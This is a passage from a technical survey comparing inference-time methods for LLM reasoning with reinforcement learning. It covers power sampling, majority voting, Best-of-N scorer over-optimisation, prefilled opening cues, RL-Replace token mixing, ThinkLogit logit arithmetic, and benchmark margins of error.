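On MATH500, power sampling beat standard sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) scored another 9.6 to 10.9 points higher. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. It also didn't widen the range of problems solved. With eight responses per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems under power sampling and 408 under standard sampling.

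Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. It helped Qwen3-4B-Base on the 2025 problems, but only to about the level of greedy decoding, and it did slightly worse than standard sampling in the other three comparisons. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0% with both power sampling and standard sampling.

With power sampling, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Any method that favors likely text is prone to loops. Once a model has repeated a passage a few times, the next repetition is almost certain, so it barely lowers the probability of the whole response, whereas new reasoning lowers it at every uncertain step.

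Unfinished responses don't explain the whole gap, though. Over all 120 problems, power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base was right about 10.9% of the time. If every unfinished response had reached an answer and been right as often as the finished ones, the figure would be about 14%, still well below the RL model's 19.3%.

The sampler may have been at a disadvantage because it had too few rewriting attempts. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, but with a limit of 8,192 tokens, each block can hold 512 tokens instead of 192. This gives far fewer attempts per token, and Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more attempts. More computation might therefore improve the AIME scores, although the stuck chains that Talwar and colleagues observed give little reason to expect a large improvement.

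The gap to reinforcement learning was about 4 points in Karan and Du's experiment and 10 or more here. What the training changed may explain much of the difference. Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote responses of about the same length as the base model's. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, the median length of its training responses grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and the share without a valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%. Their RL model also checked its work far more often. A longer solution with more checking is less probable as text, so sharpening does not favor it.

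### Which premises survive, and for which tasks

At the scales tested here, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing responses it could already produce occasionally. The stronger claim, that it moves the model towards responses with high total probability, fits short solutions to MATH500 problems, but fits poorly once training teaches the model to write at length.

Likelihood is a useful guide to correctness on mathematics problems that the model already solves fairly often, provided that the texts being compared are similar in length. On GPQA the evidence is mixed. Karan and Du report gains of 1.5 to 7 points over low temperature, while Talwar and colleagues find almost none from Power-SMC. On AIME, where a base model is wrong about nine times in ten, its most likely response is usually wrong too.

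The premise about samplers fails for responses of realistic length. This is fortunate for base models, because the exact target would favor nearly empty responses. The MATH500 gains don't depend on the premise, since a plain search for likely text recovers most of them.

Sampling alone came within 4 points of reinforcement learning (RL) on MATH500 for two Qwen2.5 models whose RL versions wrote short solutions. It scored about 10 points below the RL versions of newer models, and it did not match RL on AIME. Whether it can match RL on programming is still unknown, because every RL model in these comparisons had trained on mathematics.

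## Voting and selection among several answers

Most of the scores in the comparison with reinforcement learning came from one response per problem, but a power sampler generates many times as much text as the response it returns. The same compute could be used to generate several ordinary responses and choose among them with a rule such as majority vote or Best-of-N.

### When a vote beats a single response

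A vote can be right even if most of the responses are wrong. The correct answer only has to be more common than any other single answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and divides its errors equally among three wrong answers. Each wrong answer then appears in 20% of responses, so the correct one is twice as common as any rival. On a harder problem, the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and its other errors never repeat. If the vote breaks ties at random, its chances of being right are:

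| Responses in the vote | First problem | Harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 32% |
| 5 | 51% | 36% |
| 101 | 99% | 11% |

A few votes help even on a hard problem where the most popular answer is wrong, because they filter out errors that never repeat. Further votes only make that wrong answer more certain to win. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof that, as the number of responses grows, the vote becomes certain to select the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. This happens because each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability under the model.

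Wrong responses to real problems are often spread across many different answers. In the public set of MATH500 responses that Bay and Yearick analyzed, the correct answer made up more than half of the responses on only 20% of problems, but the vote was right on 45%, so more than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong.

A test set normally contains some problems where voting helps and others where it hurts. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that the overall score can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added. For example, suppose the model solves half the problems 85% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, and each problem has only one possible wrong answer. Accuracy is 62.5% with one response and 64.6% with three, but it falls towards 50% as more are added.

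Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, using at least 64 responses per question from two small instruction-tuned models. A vote among 64 responses was less accurate than a single response on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The average can rise even when voting hurts most questions, because a question that the model gets right 20% of the time can lose only 20 points, while one that it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60. Counting harmed questions also gives a drop from 2% to zero the same weight as a drop of 40 points, which makes voting look worse than it is.

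Still, using the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question would have given much higher accuracy, about 49% for Qwen and 44% for Llama. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the same responses determined both the choice and the score. Bahuguna tried a rule that needs no answer key. It draws eight responses, accepts the leading answer if at least three-quarters agree, and otherwise holds the full vote. The rule used about a third fewer responses than always voting but was no more accurate. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness, and on the questions where Llama's responses agreed most, the leading answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

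### Why a high pass@k does not guarantee a good vote

When responses are independent, pass@k on a problem depends only on how often the model is right, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on whether the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, so that pass@8 is 94% on both. If the wrong answers never repeat on the first problem and are all the same on the second, a vote among eight responses is right 77% of the time on the first and 13% on the second.

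*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) concludes that, with a perfect checker, more varied responses help as long as the correct answer has some chance of appearing. Voting works only if the correct answer ranks first, and extra variety can lower its rank. Karan and Du's finding that power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO therefore doesn't show whether voting would work well on power sampling's responses.

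### Best-of-N as a change of distribution

A response with probability p appears among N draws with probability at most Np, by the union bound. Best-of-N therefore can't make any response more than N times as probable as it was in a single draw, a fixed limit that the power distribution doesn't have.

Within that limit, the change in a response's probability depends on its rank by score. If it scores higher than a fraction u of the model's output, and ties are rare, Best-of-N multiplies its probability by about N × u^(N−1). With N = 4, the highest-scoring responses become four times as probable, median responses become half as probable, and responses that outscore only a quarter of the output become one-sixteenth as probable.

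The limit also applies to the scorer's mistakes. If a scorer badly overrates some wrong responses that make up 1% of the model's output, Best-of-32 could return them up to 32% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this argument to bound the damage from an imperfect scorer, and their bound grows with N. They also prove that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method when success means winning pairwise comparisons. To avoid tuning N so carefully, they propose returning a random response from the top 1/M of the batch, such as one of the top 64 when N = 1,024 and M = 16. No response can then become more than M times as probable, however large N is.

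### Total likelihood, mean likelihood and trained scorers

The score that takes the least computation is the probability that the model itself gives each response. Total likelihood favors short responses. For example, a 100-token response with an average token probability of 0.90 is about 130 times as probable as a 300-token response with an average of 0.95. Mean likelihood ranks the longer one higher, and it worked better for the base model in Talwar and colleagues' MATH500 test. But a response stuck in a loop keeps adding nearly certain tokens, which raises its mean likelihood.

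A third option is to measure confidence only at the final answer. Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter that Qwen2.5-7B chose with that of the next most likely letter. Even when a response differed from the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times as probable as the runner-up. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives almost all the probability to one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. Across all questions, confidence was slightly higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. But a selector has to choose among responses to the same question, and within a question Bahuguna found no detectable difference.

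A trained scorer, or reward model, can judge a response by its content instead of its probability, but it can also make systematic mistakes. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains why those mistakes can matter more as N grows. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring wrong one, so for large N the result depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions.

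If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Say that correct responses have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With n = 10, the expected maxima are about 3.6 for correct responses and 3.2 for wrong ones. With n = 1,000 they are 5.2 and 5.6, and Best-of-N now tends to pick a wrong response. Setting the two formulas equal gives the crossover point,

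n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. In this example, n* is about 90. The formula ignores how many responses of each kind there are. If correct responses are rare, wrong ones get many more chances at a high score, and the crossover comes sooner.

Yano and colleagues checked the theory with six trained scorers and 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. In 71% of cases, correct responses had the higher average score but wrong ones had the greater spread, which is the pattern that eventually makes a larger N harmful. One of the scorers, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave these accuracies:

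| N | All problems | Problems with reward hacking | All, with early stopping | Reward hacking, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 33.5% | 15.7% | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 16.2% | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 14.2% | 38.3% | 15.1% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 8.6% |

Reward hacking here means selecting for a higher score eventually makes the answer worse. Those columns contain only problems where this happened, so their steep fall doesn't show how common reward hacking is. Over all problems, accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192. The early-stopping rule fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, takes the curve with the higher mean to represent correct responses, and stops sampling once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. At the largest N, it used 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

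### How sharpening can spoil a vote

Power sampling makes single responses more accurate, and it can also supply the responses for a vote. But the two methods can work against each other, because sharpening doesn't depend on which responses share an answer.

Suppose a model has three ways of reaching the correct answer, each with probability 0.12. One path to a wrong answer has probability 0.20, and 44 stray paths, each with its own wrong answer, have probability 0.01. Raising each path's probability to the power α and rescaling gives:

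| α | Correct answer | Main wrong answer | Stray answers | Correct answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.0002 | −0.44 |

Sharpening to α = 2 makes a single response more likely to be correct because it removes most of the stray answers. But it raises the probability of the main wrong answer even more. For the correct answer to beat that wrong answer 95% of the time, a vote needs about 1,900 responses at α = 2, compared with about 56 ordinary responses. Above α ≈ 2.15, the wrong answer is more common than the correct one, and no number of votes will help.

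In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) looked for this effect in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They drew eight ordinary responses to each problem and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each response by p(x)³. The responses already appear with probability p(x), so this weighting estimates the power distribution at α = 4. For code, where two programs rarely match exactly, they replaced the vote with a method that finds the most typical response. The last column shows results for SoftSat, their proposed fix.

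| Test set | Model | One response | Equal vote | Power weights | SoftSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (code) | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench (mathematics) | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
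| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

Power weights scored below the equal vote in seven of the nine settings. The largest drop was 18.5 points, for Nemotron-4B on mathematics.

Yang and colleagues give two explanations. Coverage mismatch, the problem in the worked example, occurs when sharpening favors a few dominant paths over the many moderately probable ones that support the same answer. In one setting, the typical share of correct responses rose from 43% to 46%, but the correct answer went from 13 points ahead of its strongest rival to 7 points behind. Dose mismatch means that the same α has very different effects on different problems. If one response is 10 times as probable as another, power weights at α = 4 favor it by a factor of 1,000. If it is 10 billion times as probable,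 the factor is 10³⁰, and the other response has effectively no influence.

With only eight long responses, that second situation is probably common, so the power weights often amount to choosing the response with the highest total likelihood. Nemotron's mathematics score is consistent with this, since it fell below the score for a single response. The loss of voting can't explain that by itself, but a preference for very short responses could. The experiment is therefore better evidence against weighting by total likelihood than against voting on the output of a real power sampler. Yang and colleagues compared repeated Power-SMC runs with a weighted shortcut and got the same answer on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But the shortcut weighted the final texts of a Power-SMC run, not ordinary responses, and the questions were easy enough that both versions scored about 91%.

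SoftSat weights each response by its likelihood rank among the responses to the same problem, so the weights no longer depend on how far apart the likelihoods are. The weight stops growing three-quarters of the way up the ranking. In a batch of eight, the top three responses get equal weight, only about one and a half times that of the lowest. SoftSat thus repairs likelihood weighting mostly by sharpening the vote much less, and it does little more than settle ties and close votes. Across nine settings, it scored higher than the equal vote in five, by at most 1.5 points, tied in one, and scored up to a point lower in three.

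### Sharpening answers instead of responses

Another way to remove the conflict is to add up the responses that share an answer before raising anything to a power. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, define the target as

π(a) ∝ m(a)^α

where m(a) is the total probability of all the reasoning that leads to answer a. In the worked example, α = 4 now gives the correct answer a probability of 0.91, compared with 0.28 when sharpening acts on separate paths. As α grows, the target approaches the model's most common answer, which is also what a very large vote returns.

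To approximate this target, the sampler writes several independent pieces of reasoning and then a single shared answer. For each token of the answer, it multiplies the probabilities that the token has after the different pieces of reasoning, so it favors tokens that all of them support. This helps most with programs, which can do the same thing in many different words. Arzhantsev and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 models that already write out their reasoning before answering. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with 32 pieces of reasoning for both voting and marginal sharpening:

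| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary response | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| Majority vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| Marginal sharpening | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |

HumanEval+ adds stricter tests to HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench uses recent programming-contest problems. Power sampling did worse than one ordinary response on MATH500 and scored 89.0% on HumanEval+ and 30.3% on LiveCodeBench. Some of the large gain from voting on MATH500 may reflect the 8,192-token limit. The smaller 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 80.6% with one response, which suggests that the larger model often reached the limit before finishing. A batch of 32 responses is likely to include some that finished.

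### Keeping more reasoning paths in the population

*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) targets the same power distribution as Power-SMC but changes how the population of texts is managed. Power-SMC repeatedly copies texts, which can leave a population descended from only a few beginnings. A vote among those texts then counts much of the same reasoning several times.

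The method uses an existing resampling algorithm, Chopthin. It lets texts carry unequal weights forward instead of resetting the weights to be equal, but keeps the largest weight within about 5.8 times the smallest. Chopthin leaves texts with moderate weights alone, splits very heavy ones into copies that share the weight, and drops light ones at random, though they have a better chance of survival than before. At the end, the method merges identical texts, groups equivalent answers and returns the answer supported by the most distinct texts. Power-SMC instead draws one text according to its weight.

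Ahmadi and colleagues ran both methods with 32 texts and α = 2, on three models and five test sets. With Chopthin, the final population contained a correct answer more often in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and test set. The full method was at least as accurate as Power-SMC in 14 of them, and its largest lead was 10.6 points.

Most of that improvement came from the vote. Adding the vote to ordinary Power-SMC raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, and switching to Chopthin added another 0.9. With the vote, Chopthin did better in nine comparisons, tied in two and did worse in four. The 10.6-point gain was for Qwen3-4B on GPQA, where accuracy rose from 29.8% to 40.4%, but a single ordinary response from the same model scored 39.9%. Ahmadi and colleagues don't report a vote among 32 ordinary responses, so it's unclear from their results whether sharpening helped the vote.

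## Changing the opening words, contrasting models and borrowing tokens

Reweighting and voting work with responses that the model generates by itself from the original prompt. A sampler can also intervene during generation by supplying the first words, replacing some tokens or using another model to adjust the next-token scores. These interventions leave the weights frozen but can add information from outside the model's own distribution.

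### A two-token opening

The intervention that takes the least compute is prefilling, which means writing the first few tokens of the response and letting the model continue. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) prefilled two tokens. For Olmo-3-7B, an open base model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a period followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay". This opening, or cue, raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 42.2% to 77.9%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75.0%.

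They found the cue as follows:

1. List the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model itself considers most probable, averaged over 30 problems from the MATH training set.
2. Generate 16 responses to each problem from each opening, or 9,600 responses in all.
3. Discard any opening that leaves many more responses without a final answer. From the rest, pick the one whose final answers agree most, measured by their average entropy.

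The search doesn't use the correct answers. Like a majority vote, it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. This worked well for Olmo-3-7B. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues later tested 500 openings on MATH500, the one the search had chosen scored within 1.1 points of the best. But for Llama-3.1-8B, the opening with the most agreement was the end-of-text token, presumably because the search counts all missing answers as the same answer. None of the openings they tried got that model above about 2% with the same prompt.

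To see what prefilling preserves, split the probability of a response to prompt x into an opening c and a continuation y:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Prefilling sets the first factor to 1 and leaves the second alone. Each continuation is an exact draw given the opening. Compared with the original distribution, every response that starts with c becomes 1/p(c | x) times as probable, and all others become impossible. Olmo-3-7B gave its cue an average probability of 0.138, so the factor is roughly seven. (The experiments used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, so strictly this applies to the adjusted distribution.)

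Sharpening each token's distribution separately would have pushed Olmo-3-7B toward an opening that usually preceded a wrong answer. Its most likely opening was a period and a single line break, with an average probability of 0.38. At temperature 0.6, 56% of its ordinary MATH500 responses started this way, and only 25% of those were correct. Another 29% started with a period and a blank line, and 72% of those were correct.

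### Reasoning or formatting?

A line break can affect accuracy this much because a base model treats the prompt as text to continue, and the last sentence of this prompt had no period. When the model added the period and a single line break, the next word was most often "Answer" or "Problem". Responses that continued with "Answer" were right 14% of the time, and those that continued with "Problem" were right 1% of the time. In one example, the model restated the task, listed some steps and never calculated anything. The 42.2% baseline therefore includes many responses in which the model barely attempted the problem.

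Two other results fit this explanation. The blank line without "Okay" scored 76.6%, almost the same as the full cue. Pass@16 rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%, so the model could already solve nearly all these problems within 16 tries.

Still, the cue affects more than how the final answer is presented. Phrases that check earlier steps appeared in 97% of the responses that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". Four worked examples, which show the model what a complete solution looks like, left its accuracy at 38.8%, and adding the cue raised it to 67.5%. Length alone doesn't explain the gain either, since some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as the cue and scored below the baseline.

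The training data explains where the effect comes from. Late in pretraining, Olmo-3-7B learned from machine-written reasoning traces, 83% of which begin with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and repeated that stage of training. These are the MATH500 scores with each word prefilled after the blank line:

| Training data | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
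|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| As above, and "Question:" labels replaced by "Okay," | 0.2 | 40.1 |

With the original data, "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, but with the edited data it led to a worked solution. "Okay" kept its effect after the first edit, probably because the model had learned the association earlier in pretraining. It lost that effect once the data used the word to introduce short questions and answers.

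The cue selects the kind of document the model writes, and one kind this model can write is a long solution that includes checks of earlier steps. "Eliciting reasoning" is a fair description, but the developers had already put many examples of that reasoning into the base model's training data. Much of the measured gain comes from the model no longer producing the wrong kind of document.

### How far the cue goes, and whether choosing it is tuning

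The comparison with reinforcement learning depends on the test and on how good the RL model is. Qwen3-14B's cue was "Alright" and a comma.

| Test set | Olmo-3-7B | With cue | RL model | Qwen3-14B | With cue | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME24 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
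| AIME25 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On AIME24, the cue recovered only about half of the Olmo RL model's gain. The Qwen cue did about as well as its RL model even on this benchmark, but that model was trained for only 300 steps, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. The Olmo RL model also has problems, since it does worse on grade-school arithmetic than on competition mathematics. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think, which had much more extensive training after pretraining, scored 92.1% and 96.5% on MATH500, far higher than the cue did.

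Choosing the cue is a form of tuning. The search picks a setting for each combination of model and prompt, using problems similar to those in MATH500, and the baseline gets no equivalent search. But the tuning is light. It uses no answer key or test problems, and the same cue was then used for every test set. Having information about which answers are correct doesn't guarantee a better opening, either. GEPA, an automatic prompt optimizer, had that information, but the nine-token opening it found for Olmo-3-7B scored 67.0% on MATH500 and 9.3% on AIME24, below the score with no cue.

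A bigger worry is that all these scores depend heavily on the prompt. An RL version of the larger Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH500 with the prompt used in its training and 54.3% with another standard prompt. Adding a cue to the second prompt raised the score to 92.4%. SmolLM3-3B gained 31 points from a cue under one prompt but nothing when the cue followed four worked examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in many of the power-sampling experiments, gained at most 3 points from any opening tested, and starting with "Okay" lowered its score.

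When a cue works, it takes very little compute. Without the cue, Olmo-3-7B needed a vote among nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single response with the cue.

### Where reinforcement learning changes a response

If two tokens can recover most of an RL model's gain on MATH500, perhaps the training changed little else. Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested this by letting one Olmo model begin a response and the other finish it:

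| Opening from | Rest from base model | Rest from RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.7 | 43.7 |
| RL model | 77.7 | 75.1 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the opening. But the switch came two tokens after the first blank line, so if the base model answered immediately, its answer may have been fixed before the RL model took over. That would make the RL model's continuations look less useful than they are.

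On harder problems, the opening accounts for much less. Zhang and colleagues used 120 AIME problems to compare a fixed opening with RL-Replace, their hybrid of Qwen3-4B-Base and its RL version. The hybrid, which had a higher pass@256 than the RL model, compares the two models' most probable next tokens at each position, given the same text. If they match, it samples from the base model as usual. If they differ, which happens at about 4% of positions, it uses the RL model's token.

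| Method | Pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.61 | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74 | 51% |
| RL-Replace | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32 | 100% |

Every RL-Replace response also began with "Alright", so we can compare the rows to separate the effect of the opening from that of later changes. The opening word adds 3.2 points. Taking the base model's top token at the disagreements, rather than sampling there, adds another 1.5. Using the RL model's token instead adds 3.7 more. Both versions use the same rule to decide when to intervene, so this last gain must come from the RL model's choices.

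The 35% figure is the least reliable. The base model's score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated runs, and adding the next word of the RL model's usual opening halved the gain. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. In 43% of the RL-Replace responses, the base model's top choice for the first token was "Assistant", which continues the chat layout instead of answering the question. The evidence for the later replacements is stronger, with a combined gain of 5.2 points over "Alright" alone and a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 7.6.

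One AIME problem is to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The solutions fall into two families, with 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other. In an RL-Replace response, the base model added these to get 118 and was about to start a new section, but RL-Replace substituted the RL model's token, "Wait". The base model then checked for overlap, found one pair in both families and gave the correct answer, 117. On its own, it had failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

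Zhang and colleagues tried several rules for inserting "Wait" more often, but these made the results worse. Accuracy fell to 4.5% when "Wait" was forced each time the base model began a new section after a formula, and to 6.3% when it was forced whenever it was among the five most probable tokens. Under the second rule, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. In a sample of successful RL-Replace responses, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were openings, pauses or the prefix "Re".

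The 4% intervention is also larger than it sounds. RL-Replace responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as many as the RL model's own, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per response, and each one changes the text from which the base model continues. Wang, Dravid and colleagues found the largest differences between base and RL models in the first two tokens and only small average differences afterwards. This may be because averaging hides a few hundred choices that matter.

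These methods still depend on training. RL-Replace needs a finished RL model at every step, both to find where the two models' top tokens disagree and to supply the replacements. It takes more compute than running the RL model alone and scores slightly lower on AIME. It uses the base model's distribution only where the top tokens agree, and takes the RL model's token everywhere else.

Finding the right positions is easier than getting the base model to produce the right tokens there. A classifier that used mainly the base model's own confidence could identify the positions where the two models' probabilities differed most, ranking such a position above an ordinary one about 97% of the time. But applying power sampling only at the positions it flagged gave 9.8%, no better than the base model.

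Mixing the models within a response worked better over many attempts than switching between them from one response to the next. Zhang and colleagues compared RL-Replace with a procedure that generated a random 92% of responses entirely with the RL model and the rest with the base model. The two methods had nearly identical pass@1 scores, but with 256 attempts the switching procedure did no better than the RL model alone and scored 6 points lower than RL-Replace.

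### Adding the difference between two models

Training a small model costs far less than training a large one, so another approach is to train the small model and transfer the change. It builds on contrastive decoding, which compares two sets of logits, z⁺ and z⁻, at each step. Wang and colleagues give the general form in their survey of decoding methods:

softmax( z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

Contrasting two distributions multiplies each token's probability under the first, p⁺, by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales, where p⁻ is the token's probability under the second. Tokens that are more probable under the first distribution than under the second gain probability relative to the rest. The two distributions can come from a strong model and a weak one, or from one model with and without a supporting document. If the second distribution were uniform, the result would be ordinary sharpening at temperature 1/(1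 + α).

ThinkLogit, which Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, introduced, adds the difference between two small models to the logits of a large frozen one:

new logits = large model + α × (small trained model − small untrained model)

With α = 1, the large model's probabilities change by the same factors as the small model's did in training, and are then rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose the only candidates are "So" and "Wait", and the large model gives "Wait" a probability of 0.05. If training raised the small model's probability for "Wait" from 0.02 to 0.40, the factor is 20 for "Wait" and 0.60/0.98 = 0.61 for "So". After rescaling, the large model writes "Wait" 63% of the time. The result still depends on the large model's original probabilities. If it had given "Wait" a probability of only 0.001, the figure would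 be 3%.

ThinkLogit has some theoretical basis. Under the reward-and-penalty objective that links reinforcement learning to the power distribution, ideal training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. The ratio of the trained small model's probabilities to the untrained one's therefore reflects the reward, and multiplying the large model's *whole-response* probabilities by this ratio would give the result of ideally training the large model with the same reward and penalty. ThinkLogit applies the ratio one token at a time and rescales at each step, so it only approximates that result, much as low temperature approximates the power distribution.

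The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, a larger base model than most in this field. The small trained model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Each score is an average over eight responses per problem:

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500, hardest level | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained model | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 |
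| Large frozen model | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 |
| ThinkLogit | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 |
| Large model trained on 1,000 long solutions | 32.9 | 25.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 51.9 | 58.0 |
| Large model trained on 800,000 long solutions | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 |

AMC23 is a set of 40 problems from an easier contest than AIME. ThinkLogit beat both of the models it combined on all six tests, though it barely beat the small one on AIME25. The average rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, a relative gain that Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues report as 21.5%. Training the small model further to correct the large model's mistakes raised the relative gain to 24.2%. Training the large model on 1,000 examples gained more than twice as much as ThinkLogit did.

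"Without training" in the title refers only to the large model. The ability to reason at length came from DeepSeek-R1 through the small model, so these results are weak evidence of what Qwen2.5-32B could do by itself. The method is most useful to someone who can't train the large model but can see its logits. It also works across model families after a one-time matching of their vocabularies, and it raised EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct's score on MATH500 by 25.9 points.

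Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues also tried small models trained by reinforcement learning. One raised Qwen2.5-32B's scores on AIME24 and AIME25 by 2.9 points each. Another raised the scores of a large model, which could already reason at length, by 1.7 and 2.9 points respectively. Each test has 30 problems, and with eight responses to each problem, 2.9 points is seven more correct responses out of 240, so these gains are suggestive at best.

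The two extra models add only about a tenth to the number of parameters, but the responses get much longer. On AIME25, the average length rose from 1,103 to 5,977 tokens. Length by itself didn't help. Inserting "Wait" whenever the large model was about to stop brought its responses to about 8,000 tokens but lowered its score from 8.3% to 7.1%.

The first version of the paper also shows how sensitive the method is to its settings:

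| Setting | AIME25 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| Large model alone (α = 0) | 8.3 | 57.2 |
| α = 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 |
| α = 1 | 19.2 | 62.2 |
| α = 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 |
| α = 1, guidance from the first token | 17.9 | 50.9 |

Half the guidance did worse than none, although we would expect it to give about half the benefit. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues don't explain the dip, which they measured on two of the test sets used for the main results. α = 1 is the natural default, but anyone using other models would need to check it again.

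The last row is also odd compared with the prefilling results. In all the other ThinkLogit runs in the table, the large model generates the first 100 tokens without guidance, because guidance from the start tended to produce repetitive text. With prefilling, however, outside help benefited Olmo-3-7B most in those first tokens.

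## What a small benchmark can and cannot show

Many of the comparisons so far depend on differences of only a few problems. The four power samplers scored within seven problems of one another on MATH500, and one of ThinkLogit's gains on AIME was seven correct responses out of 240. To interpret gaps this small, readers need to know how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Papers often omit this information. Karan and Du, for example, report each score without an error bar.

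### The margin of error on one score

Suppose a test draws n problems at random from a large pool, and a method that solves a share p of the pool gives one response to each. The score will vary from one such test to the next, with a standard deviation of

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

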